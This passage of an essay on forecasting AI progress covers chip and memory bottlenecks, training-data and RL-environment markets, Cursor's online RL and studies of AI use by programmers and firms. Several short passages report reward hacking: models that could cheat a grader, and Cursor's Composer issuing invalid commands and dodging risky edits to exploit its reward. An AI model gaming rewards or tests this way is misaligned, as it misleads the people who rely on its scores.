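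By contrast, the same four companies' share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) use rose from between 64% and 68% in 2024 to nearly 100% in the second half of 2025. Newer chips need much more HBM. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the H200. American export controls also freed some supply by cutting off Chinese buyers, but the four companies soon used that too. Packaging no longer limited chip output in 2025, so a forecaster who tracked only packaging capacity, which grew by about 70% that year, might have wrongly expected output to grow with it.

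AI chip designers used only about a tenth of advanced logic wafers in 2025, but makers of phones and PCs wanted those wafers too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding these customers. HBM and CoWoS have few other buyers to outbid, so AI companies had to wait for new capacity to get more of them.

These figures are estimates based on company accounts and, for packaging, analysts' capacity numbers. They stop at the end of 2025, and the data for 2026 are mainly forecasts and trade reports. SemiAnalysis forecast that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD were moving new chips to N3 at the same time. It also expected effective use of N3 to exceed 100% of capacity in the second half of 2026, which is possible because TSMC can do some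 of the processing steps in other fabs.

Advanced wafers and CoWoS packaging were both still in short supply as of July 2026, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026), published in the trade publication DIGITIMES. In May, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) reported that the shortage was still affecting other industries in September, and raised the possibility of too much capacity later.

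Memory is the most likely bottleneck in late 2026, with N3 wafers close behind. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the scarcest component when the estimates ended, and its makers had little left to sell. N3 supply has more slack because wafers meant for smartphones can be moved to AI. SemiAnalysis calculated that moving a quarter of them would allow another 700,000 Rubin chips or 1.5 million TPU v7s, but those chips would still need HBM. Memory companies can convert ordinary production lines to make HBM, though it takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of standard memory. If SemiAnalysis was right about N3, N3 wafers could become the tighter bottleneck in 2027. Nobody has published figures on actual use in 2026 that would settle which is scarcer.

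### From packaged wafers to training runs

A forecaster can turn packaging capacity into training compute in a few steps. The number of chips is:

chips = wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Analysts expect TSMC to have capacity for 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. If capacity is 100,000 and the four large designers use 85% of it, about the same share as in late 2025, they would use 85,000 wafers a month.

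The number of packages per wafer depends on the size of the interposer. If it is a square of 3,000 square millimetres, which is plausible for a large chip surrounded by memory, about 15 fit on a 12-inch wafer. The wafer has the area of about 23 such squares, but squares don't fill a circle. Packaging succeeds 95% to 99% of the time for TPUs. At a 97% success rate, 85,000 wafers a month would yield about 1.24 million chips (85,000 × 15 × 0.97). If each chip is as powerful as a TPU v7, that is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents a month, or 8.5 million a quarter.

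The sales data offer a rough check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. If that was the level at the end of 2025, after the stock had tripled, about 10 million were added that year. If annual sales then grew 2.5-fold, they would reach 25 million in 2026. At that growth rate, the last quarter would account for about a third of the year's sales, or 8.5 million. The close match is partly luck, since Rubin chips are more powerful than the TPU v7 and some other chips are weaker, but it suggests that the assumptions aren't far off.

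An H100 can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision, and Epoch AI assumes that training uses 30% of this. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one H100 would perform about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, and a month's production of 2.8 million H100-equivalents would perform about 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest known training run at the time of the estimate. One month's production of chips could therefore train about 13 models on the scale of Grok 4 in three months, or one model with 13 times the compute.

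Twelve packages per wafer would be enough for about 11 models, and 20 would be enough for about 18. Training at 8-bit precision could nearly double any of these numbers. The lead time is fairly short. Chips that TSMC packages in December 2026 would go on sale around February 2027, and a 90-day run that started immediately would end in May. Installing the chips and testing the finished model would take more time.

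No developer will get a whole month of the world's chips, so 13 is only an upper limit. The number of large training runs depends much more on who buys the chips and how they use them.

### What production cannot show

Customs records show roughly where the chips go. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total.

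It is harder to tell which company uses the chips. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but its owner may rent it out. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories, whose share is changing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. Even if global chip production had stayed flat, OpenAI could have trained larger models by taking a bigger share.

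A company also has to divide its chips between training new models and serving users, and the same chip can do both. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as quarterly chip sales have grown since 2024. Developers have managed this partly by running more chips in parallel and training for longer. A forecaster who assumed that training compute would grow only as fast as chip sales would have guessed too low. But developers can't keep raising the share of chips used for training forever, and Edelman and Ho expected them to sustain the fivefold rate for only another year or two. Slower growth in training compute wouldn't necessarily mean slower growth in capability.

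Serving users may also start to take chips away from training. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models, in tokens per second, is more than tripling each year, but that demand at current prices may be growing tenfold each year. The levels are very uncertain. At the end of 2025, the world's chips could have produced from 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second, depending on how much text the model had to process with each request, and demand was between 200 million and 4 billion. If demand grows faster than supply, developers will have to raise prices, turn customers away or train less, and chip sales wouldn't show which of these happened.

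H100-equivalents are also a poor guide to how useful a chip is for a particular job, because they reflect only theoretical peak arithmetic speed. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the earlier text from memory, and large models run on many chips that must exchange data. A chip with fast memory and fast connections can therefore serve more users than another with the same arithmetic speed. This matters most for agents, which accumulate a lot of text over long tasks.

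Epoch AI built an Inference Performance Index that takes memory and communication into account. Epoch reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. If both rates held for a second year, capacity for agents would have grown about 21-fold over the two years and computing capacity about sevenfold. Even with perfect sales data, a forecast of how much work agents could do based on chip sales would then be too low by a factor of three.

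## Watching the collection of training data

Unlike chip sales, the collection of training data might show which skills will improve, since records of how accountants close a company's books won't teach a model to perform surgery. In July 2026, the AI researcher Will Depue argued in *A Stargate for Data* that data collection now sets the pace of AI progress. He wants a data project on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres.

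As evidence, he points out that models do well at skills people had already documented online, such as programming. Where models do badly, he finds that the records are almost always private, expensive, on paper or nonexistent. He calls the internet a one-time subsidy, because people spent decades digitising their knowledge with no thought of training AI. He estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text and expects developers to use it up soon. Reinforcement learning (RL) added a second source of training data, maths and coding problems with checkable answers, but the hard ones are running out too.

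Depue thinks pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and RL could together automate most knowledge work if developers had the data, more compute and modest improvements in method. Physical work would follow about three years later. Depue says developers still lack data covering the apps, routines and odd cases that make up each job, so automation will be "directly rate-limited by our ability to collect data about it".

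Depue argues that data collection would still matter even if models learned to need less data, because even a very efficient learner can't use information that nobody recorded. He also expects the last pieces of data to be the most valuable. If a model can do 19 of the 20 steps in closing a firm's books, the firm still needs an accountant for the remaining step, so data on that step could be worth more than data on any of the others.

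Two of his three main figures, the 300 trillion tokens and the roughly $7 billion a year that he says developers pay to data vendors, are estimates. The $7 billion excludes developers' own data teams. The third figure, over $100 billion a year by 2030, is a forecast. He assumes that developers will come to treat data as equal in importance to compute, and the forecast requires spending to nearly double every year. Slator's *Global Data-for-AI Market Expected to Soar to $21.5 Billion by 2031* (2026) projects growth of only 18% a year from $9.3 billion in 2026, which would make the market about $18 billion in 2030. Slator counts only outside purchases and calls its own figure indicative, but a gap of more than fivefold is too large for definitions alone to explain.

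The claim about public text is easier to check against known training runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion, or 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, about 54 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would increase that much in about two and a half years. Developers would use up the text sooner if they trained small models on more than 20 tokens per parameter, while reusing text would make it last longer. Access is also getting worse, with about 79% of large news sites now blocking AI companies' crawlers, according to Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026).

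### How an office task becomes training data

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI. One example they give of what developers train on is a small office job, turning a raw list of sales into a pivot table that shows revenue by region.

The simplest method is demonstration. An expert does the job and explains each step, and the developer trains the model to imitate the result. This needs only one good example per task and no grader, so developers like it when good examples are easy to produce but reliable grading is hard.

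Practice in an RL environment takes more preparation. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* divides an environment into a "world", apps and tasks. The world consists of documents and messages like those in a real company, here the sales list and perhaps some emails about it. The app in this case is a working copy of Excel, which software engineers build and which might support hundreds of tasks. Each task has instructions and a grader. An accountant writes the instructions, solves the task and helps to specify what counts as success. The grader can then compare the model's table with the accountant's.

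Before training, someone has to check whether the model can cheat. For example, it might type in the right totals without building a pivot table, and a grader that tested only the totals would pass it. One founder told Barber and Denain that ruling out such tricks takes "many many iterations".

The task also has to be neither too easy nor too hard. In a common form of RL, the model makes a batch of attempts, say 64, and the training program compares each score with the batch's average, then adjusts the model to make the successful approaches more likely. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.03, so each success is 0.97 above it and each failure 0.03 below. If all 64 fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This is why several of the people interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 has a 73% chance of containing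 at least one success. If every attempt fails, a second expert can try the task without seeing the answer, to check that it is possible. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer might drop the task and move on to harder ones. It can still reuse the successful attempts as demonstrations for later models.

Data make up a large part of the cost of training a model on reinforcement learning (RL) tasks. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Suppose a developer spends $600,000 on data, buying 300 spreadsheet tasks at $1,000 each and a $300,000 copy of Excel to go with them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, cost $480, and that a developer uses each task about five times. Compute would then cost $2,400 per task, or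 $720,000 for all 300. Mechanize sells environments and has an interest in making expensive tasks look worthwhile, but if an attempt cost $1 instead of $7.50, the compute would cost only $96,000 and data would make up an even larger share of the total.

### Why programming came first

For programming, developers can skip most of this work. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the SWE-rebench project made tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The project started with 450,000 proposed changes to existing programs, many of which came with automatic tests. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the project's software then ran the tests with and without the human programmer's fix. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and all the failing tests passed afterwards. That left 21,336 tasks, under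 5% of the starting number. Having experts write that many tasks, at $200 to $2,000 each, would have cost $4 million to $43 million. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

Mathematics is simpler still, since many problems need only a question and a known answer. But in programming, tests measure only part of a solution's quality. One researcher pointed out to Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the tests and some of them are much better designed than others.

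A program can check some accounting work, such as whether two ledgers agree, but whether a cost belongs to this year or the next may depend on a contract and on someone's judgment. Legal advice and medical decisions are harder to check. Doctors and lawyers write rubrics that list what a good answer should contain, and a language model can then mark attempts against them. Marking each additional attempt takes little extra work, but people still write most of the rubrics.

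OpenAI needed human experts even to test models on such work. Its GDPval test has more than 1,000 tasks, such as filing a tax return for an invented person, drawn from 44 occupations, and experts choose between the model's work and a professional's. Kourabi and Patel report that GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, matched or beat the professional in about 71% of comparisons. That counts against the simplest version of Depue's argument, because models did well across many occupations that have far fewer training tasks than programming. But in GDPval the model receives a well-defined task and the supporting documents, while in a real office finding the documents and working out what the client wants can be much of the job.

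Depue is sure that models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as at software if developers had training data that covered those fields as well. Nobody has tested this. Code differs from law both in how much of the work is public and in how easily a computer can check it, so models' greater ability at code doesn't show which difference matters more. Legislatures and courts publish enormous amounts of text, but drafts, negotiations and private advice stay in law firms. If models remained weak at law after developers had bought plenty of those records, the difficulty of checking legal work would be the more likely explanation.

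### Whether training carries over between jobs

Watching data collection by domain is worthwhile only if training in one domain doesn't carry over too well to others. If practice at coding made models into good accountants, nobody would need to watch for the collection of accounting tasks. If nothing carried over, developers would have to collect data for every job. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the United States alone has more than 800 occupations, each with work on which nobody has yet evaluated a model. Foody runs Mercor, a company that hires experts to make training data, so he benefits if developers need data for every job.

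There is little public evidence on this. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but don't carry over as well to other abilities. Kourabi and Patel attribute models' better spreadsheets and slides directly to extra RL training, and think that access to environments played a huge part in the progress of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. None of these informed opinions comes from a controlled comparison.

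The large developers buy data for many domains at once, so a model's scores on different tests could rise together even if each dataset helped with only one kind of work. Ho and colleagues' index, which uses one number per model to predict scores on many different tests, therefore does not by itself show that training on data from one domain improves performance in others.

A proper test would train one of two copies of a model on accounting tasks, then try both copies on legal work. Developers already run similar experiments. Large Chinese buyers train with and without each vendor's data to see whether it helps, and permanently drop vendors whose data doesn't, according to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a Chinese report on the data trade. Forecasters could learn a great deal from such results if anyone published them by domain.

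The make-up of a training environment gives some idea of which skills should carry over between jobs. Accountants and lawyers both use email, spreadsheets and shared folders, so practice in a copy of Excel should help with both jobs. But their documents and the standards for judging them differ, and Foody points out that each company also has its own systems and policies. It is reasonable to guess that models will stop being clumsy with office software across many jobs at about the same time, while their professional judgment will improve one field at a time. If so, purchases of copied apps are a sign of broad progress, but predicting which profession comes next requires looking at the tasks and documents.

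### A small share of spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about 100 times Depue's estimate of payments to data vendors. If a lack of data is what holds AI back, why do companies spend so little on data?

The comparison understates the importance of data. Capital spending buys equipment that lasts for years, much of which will serve customers rather than train models. Spending on research compute is a closer match. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's at about $19 billion for 2026, while Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments. That suggests roughly $1 on environments for every $19 on research compute, though the two figures come from companies of different sizes. Exame cites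 industry reports that data make up as much as 30% of training costs for some advanced models, without saying which. Spending also understates the value of the most important dataset, the public internet, which cost developers very little.

How much data's small share of spending matters depends on how the inputs combine. If data entered Douglas and Verstyuk's formula with an exponent equal to data's share of spending, doubling the data would raise output by only 0.7% for a 1% share and 3.5% for a 5% share. If a scaling law is the better description, data could be essential despite their low cost.

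Developers would buy recordings of people at work if they lacked nothing else and could afford them. Forethought's example of 1,000 people recording their work for four months would cost about $50 million if each earned $150,000 a year. Doing the same for 800 occupations would cost $40 billion, or about 6% of the four companies' planned capital spending. No developer is known to have done anything like this, so developers either expect less from such data than Depue does or face an obstacle other than money.

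Good evidence supports the second explanation. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said their main bottleneck was maintaining quality while making more tasks. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to check that they didn't have a chatbot do the work. One founder said this difficulty was what kept his company from earning more.

Spending is also growing very fast, as one would expect if developers had recently run short. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from makers of large AI models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reports that Snorkel AI, which sells finished datasets and environments, said its annualised revenue had passed $350 million, up from roughly $20 million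 a year earlier. Some of this growth came at the expense of Scale AI. Several developers mostly stopped buying from Scale after Meta bought 49% of it in 2025, because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were after.

These revenues make $7 billion a year look about right. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Kourabi and Patel's January estimate for Surge was about $1 billion, and Snorkel's figure is $350 million. Together that is over $4 billion, before counting Scale, Turing, Handshake and dozens of smaller firms. This is still a rough check, and *Feeding the machine*, a magazine feature on the industry, says there are "no good statistics" on developers' spending.

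Annualised revenue multiplies a recent month by twelve, so it can greatly overstate what a fast-growing company took in over the year. Mercor's was $760 million at the end of 2025, more than twice its revenue for that year. Contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. The gross figure is the better guide to what developers spend, while the contractors' share is the better guide to how much expert work developers get. Valuations are a worse guide than either figure. Osawa's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a Chinese vendor that investors valued at $1 billion on $30 million of orders.

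### Why firms' records are hard to get

Paying experts to invent tasks is partly a way around firms' refusal to hand over their real records. Often firms couldn't easily share them even if they wanted to. Factories still keep some laboratory notes, quality reports and work orders on paper, and others as scans that nobody can search. One large aerospace manufacturer reportedly stored its aircraft quality test results as scanned handwritten forms. Modern machines record their settings and sensor readings, but often only on the machine itself, so the team that runs one machine may be unable to see data from the next.

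Getting permission to collect data can take longer than any of the technical work. Chip makers fear industrial espionage and may keep their factory systems off the internet. Different departments of one company can have contradictory security rules. Some employees worry that a new tool will replace them or make their results look bad, and managers may not want to share data with a rival department. A software supplier can win a contract worth millions and then struggle to get the data it needs to deliver the product. One company made would-be suppliers spend over $1 million of their own money on a secure room before it had agreed to buy anything.

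Someone then has to clean the data, which includes finding out what they mean. Suppose two columns in a factory's log are identical. They may be copies of one sensor's readings, in which case an engineer can delete one. They may also come from two sensors whose readings matched only because a particular setting was off that day. The engineer can't tell which from the log, and has to ask someone who knows the machine. AI agents can probably do much of the reformatting by now, but they would also have to ask someone who knows the machine.

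This work has to be repeated at each company, so it grows roughly in line with the number of data sources. Palantir, an American company that combines customers' data, had at least a third of its staff doing this kind of work around 2016. TSMC can copy a working production line, but an agreement with one hospital's records department does little to open up the records of another hospital.

Firms also have more reason to withhold their data as it becomes more valuable. A reader replying to Depue argues that most large companies will insist that AI developers keep none of their data, and will switch suppliers if they suspect otherwise. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen have restricted their use of Anthropic's products over worries about data, according to The Information. The reader replying to Depue suggests using models that learn on the job inside a company and send nothing back to the developer.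 This would address companies' objections, but would leave outsiders with no data purchases to track.

### Signs to watch in each domain

Hiring is the easiest sign for outsiders to see, because vendors have to advertise for experts. A sudden demand for tax accountants would suggest that some developer wants its models to do tax work. Contracts usually last at least a quarter, and the developer still has to train and release the model, so an outsider who spotted the first advertisements might get half a year's warning. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that spending on training data for photography, music and design had picked up, which by this reasoning suggested that models would improve in those fields later in the year.

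However, the experts may be writing tests for existing models or working for a bank that wants its own system. The size of a vendor's network is an even weaker indicator. Mercor claims to have more than five million experts and, according to Outlook Business, pays contractors a little over $4 million a day. That is about 80 cents per expert per day, so most of the five million can't be doing much paid work.

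Purchases of environments are closer to training. One supplier's employee told Barber and Denain that requests for RL environments outnumbered requests for tests by 10 or 20 to one. OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites, at about $20,000 each, to develop and train ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a person's behalf. Anyone who knew about those orders could have guessed what OpenAI was working on. Few people learn of such orders, because most suppliers sell under exclusive contracts, and published spending totals rarely separate environments from other data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), for instance, cites an estimate that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but gives no separate figure for environments.

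A large order can also buy little useful data. Many copied websites are too buggy to be useful, and an exclusive contract costs four to five times as much for the same tasks. Z Finance describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the people at the bottom earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Experts had carefully prepared the first 5% of the data, and the rest was padding. Some vendors also publish benchmarks and sell matching practice data, which can raise a model's score without improving its ability. A forecaster who checked the data indicator against benchmark scores could then mistake their agreement for evidence of progress.

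Licences for existing records can appear even earlier, before anyone has turned the records into tasks. News Corp has announced licensing deals worth about $400 million, and Reddit earns about $60 million a year from its own, according to Exame. But these deals mostly add text similar to what models already have, and some follow copyright disputes, so they are weak evidence about new skills. A licence for an accounting firm's working files would be far more informative, especially if it covered drafts and corrections as well as finished accounts. Developers may also get records by buying companies. Kourabi and Patel believe that AI developers are buying failed start-ups for their private code, which from the outside looks much like buying them for their staff.

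Data that developers make themselves are the hardest to see. OpenAI is building its own team of human experts, and Google already owns the office software that other developers have to copy. Language models can also write environments, and *The Training Grounds* (leehanchung, 2026) reports that one automated system does this for as little as $4 each. A fall in vendors' sales might therefore mean that developers had moved the work in-house. If models suddenly improved at tax work without any visible hiring, purchases or licences, a forecaster couldn't tell whether skills had carried over from another field, which would count against Depue, or whether a developer had quietly collected the data.

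## Watching AI at work in real jobs

Developers can also collect training data from their own customers. When an accountant corrects an entry a model proposed, the software can keep both versions. Forecasters who watch deployment care most about cases like this, where AI is a regular part of someone's job, its errors cost money and the software records the results. Occasional chatbot use is much weaker evidence.

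When firms keep paying for such work, it suggests that the model is reliable in ways that tests can miss. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, points out that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. A firm that renews its contract after a year has seen the model cope with bad scans, missing files and clients who change their minds, and still thinks it is worth its price plus the wages of the people who fix its errors. Firms can also give a model harder work over time, so real-world use, unlike a benchmark, has no maximum score.

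Deployment might also come before improvement at a task, because users' corrections become training data for it. If hospitals began using a model for billing, the developer could find out which bills staff had to redo and train the next version on the corrections. An outsider who knew about the contracts could then expect progress in billing specifically, which nobody could predict from chip sales.

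### Training on users' reactions

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes in detail one such loop at Cursor, which sells a code editor. Cursor's Tab model tries to predict the programmer's next edit at every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on programmers' reactions to its suggestions.

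Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The training program could give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average. At 10% it loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. After each round of reactions, the training program makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely, as in other reinforcement learning. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

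The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because an older version would have made different suggestions. Cursor therefore has to release each update before it can collect data for the next one. A round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which the model handles about 25 to 33 million requests.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. The model had mainly learned to withhold suggestions that programmers would have rejected. Programmers will welcome that, but it doesn't show that the model could write anything its predecessor couldn't.

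Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a round takes about five hours, including tests to catch versions that have got worse. They track user reactions, including whether Composer's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In a comparison on real users, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

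Composer also learned to exploit the reward. At first Cursor discarded examples in which Composer had issued invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide when real users are involved, whereas in a simulation it just produces a higher score. Cursor still had to notice both problems and change the reward.

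The measured gains are small, and Cursor still trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. Real use adds the person giving the instructions, who is the hardest part to simulate. Feedback from users may also slow down as agents improve. Users now react within about an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. An agent that worked alone for half a day would get far fewer reactions, though each would cover a finished piece of work.

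### Skills that need practice

Reed thinks models will need contact with users to learn most skills outside programming. In his view, models become good at what they can practise, which is why a model can pass the bar exam and still be far from ready to work as a lawyer. Web text provides little practice, because it mostly describes work and leaves out the steps. He compares learning from it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

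Like Depue, Reed believes that a more efficient learner wouldn't help where no data exist. But Depue would pay people to record their work, whereas Reed argues that some data don't exist until an AI acts in a market and people respond. For example, a model that sets prices for a shop can learn from past sales what customers did at past prices, and simulated customers have only the preferences their designers gave them. The shop has to charge a new price to find out how real customers respond to it.

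Reed therefore predicts that if an AI developer's models improved themselves inside a closed data centre, their scores would soar but their performance outside the laboratory would not keep up. Reed calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Reed admits that his claim about which data AI companies lack is partly a guess, and the evidence so far is mixed. Models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 without market feedback on whether their answers were right, though mathematics may be another exception, like programming. GPT-5.2's strong results on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, are harder for him to explain, since few of the occupations it covers had used AI as heavily as programmers had. He could reply that GDPval's tasks are already well defined, so the test leaves out much of the work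 that takes practice.

Developers could also arrange the practice themselves. Reed accepts that Anthropic could build factories and fit the workers with cameras and motion sensors, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. The practice would still come before the capability, but a forecaster who watched only customers would miss it.

Developers might also find a way for models to learn on the job as people do, so that a model could enter a new field with hardly any earlier deployment there. Reed doubts that developers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. This seems the weakest step in his argument, because they already have several real fields to test on, and a method that worked in all of them would probably work in others. One reader who replied to Reed expects that industries where deployment is easy will provide enough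 variety for models to generalise. If so, deployment would be a leading indicator of general progress but a poor guide to which field models will enter next.

Another problem is that customers' corrections can improve a model only once it is good enough for them to use. Reinforcement learning can start from a success rate of 2% or 3%, but no accountant would keep paying for a model that failed that often. Most likely, developers first use bought or simulated tasks to make a model usable, then customers adopt it and their corrections help improve it further. Deployment would then follow the first improvements in a domain and be a leading indicator only of later ones.

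### Use and usefulness among programmers

Programmers have used AI at work for longer than most people, so their experience is the best check on this order. In early 2025, some of them were using it before it measurably helped them. METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time by 38% to 39%, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers believed that AI had made them faster.

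METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to speed up their work.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later study | −4% | −15% to +9% |

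METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran agents in the background found it hard to report their hours.

The refusals show how much developers think AI helps, because those who refused gave up paid work on projects of their own choosing rather than work without it. But the developers in the first trial also thought AI helped, and they were wrong. Continued use is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, at least where users can't easily measure the benefit.

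In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who was active in the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three on each stage of the work. A commit is a saved set of changes, and developers open a pull request to have colleagues review changes before they go into the project.

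| Stage | Output after adoption, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%, but the comparison is not quite like for like. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that agents that work alone can't release software, so the researchers calculated no effect on releases for them. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

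Developers may also adopt a tool just before a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the increase. The estimate for autocomplete also fits earlier randomised trials at three companies. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) found that developers in those trials completed 26% more tasks.

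Demirer and colleagues think releases rose so little because people still have to review and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one can replace very little of the other. As an illustration, let X be the amount of code and H the amount of human review. If both start at 1 and count equally, output is:

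Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but even unlimited code would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more reviewing. This limit is like the floor in the scaling law, and it makes releases a poor measure of what models can do.

Lines of code have the opposite fault, since many may never be useful to anyone. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users need longer to find them.

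The best evidence on timing comes from developers who started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. The boost to their commits fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete saw no such rise in 2022, when its model didn't change. In this case, useful work increased after the model became more capable. The data can't show whether Anthropic had improved Opus 4.5 by training it on earlier users' activity, as a feedback loop would require.

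### Counting the firms that use AI

Evidence from other jobs comes mainly from surveys. The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, reports that the share using it to produce goods or services rose from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025. That November the Bureau started asking about AI use in any business function, and the share was 17.3%. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Because the wording changed, the figures from before and after November 2025 don't form a single trend.

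Other surveys give very different levels of AI adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights firms by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers small firms that had been through a Goldman Sachs business programme.

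| Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, September 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | 10% |
| US firms, November 2025 to January 2026 | AI in any business function | 18% |
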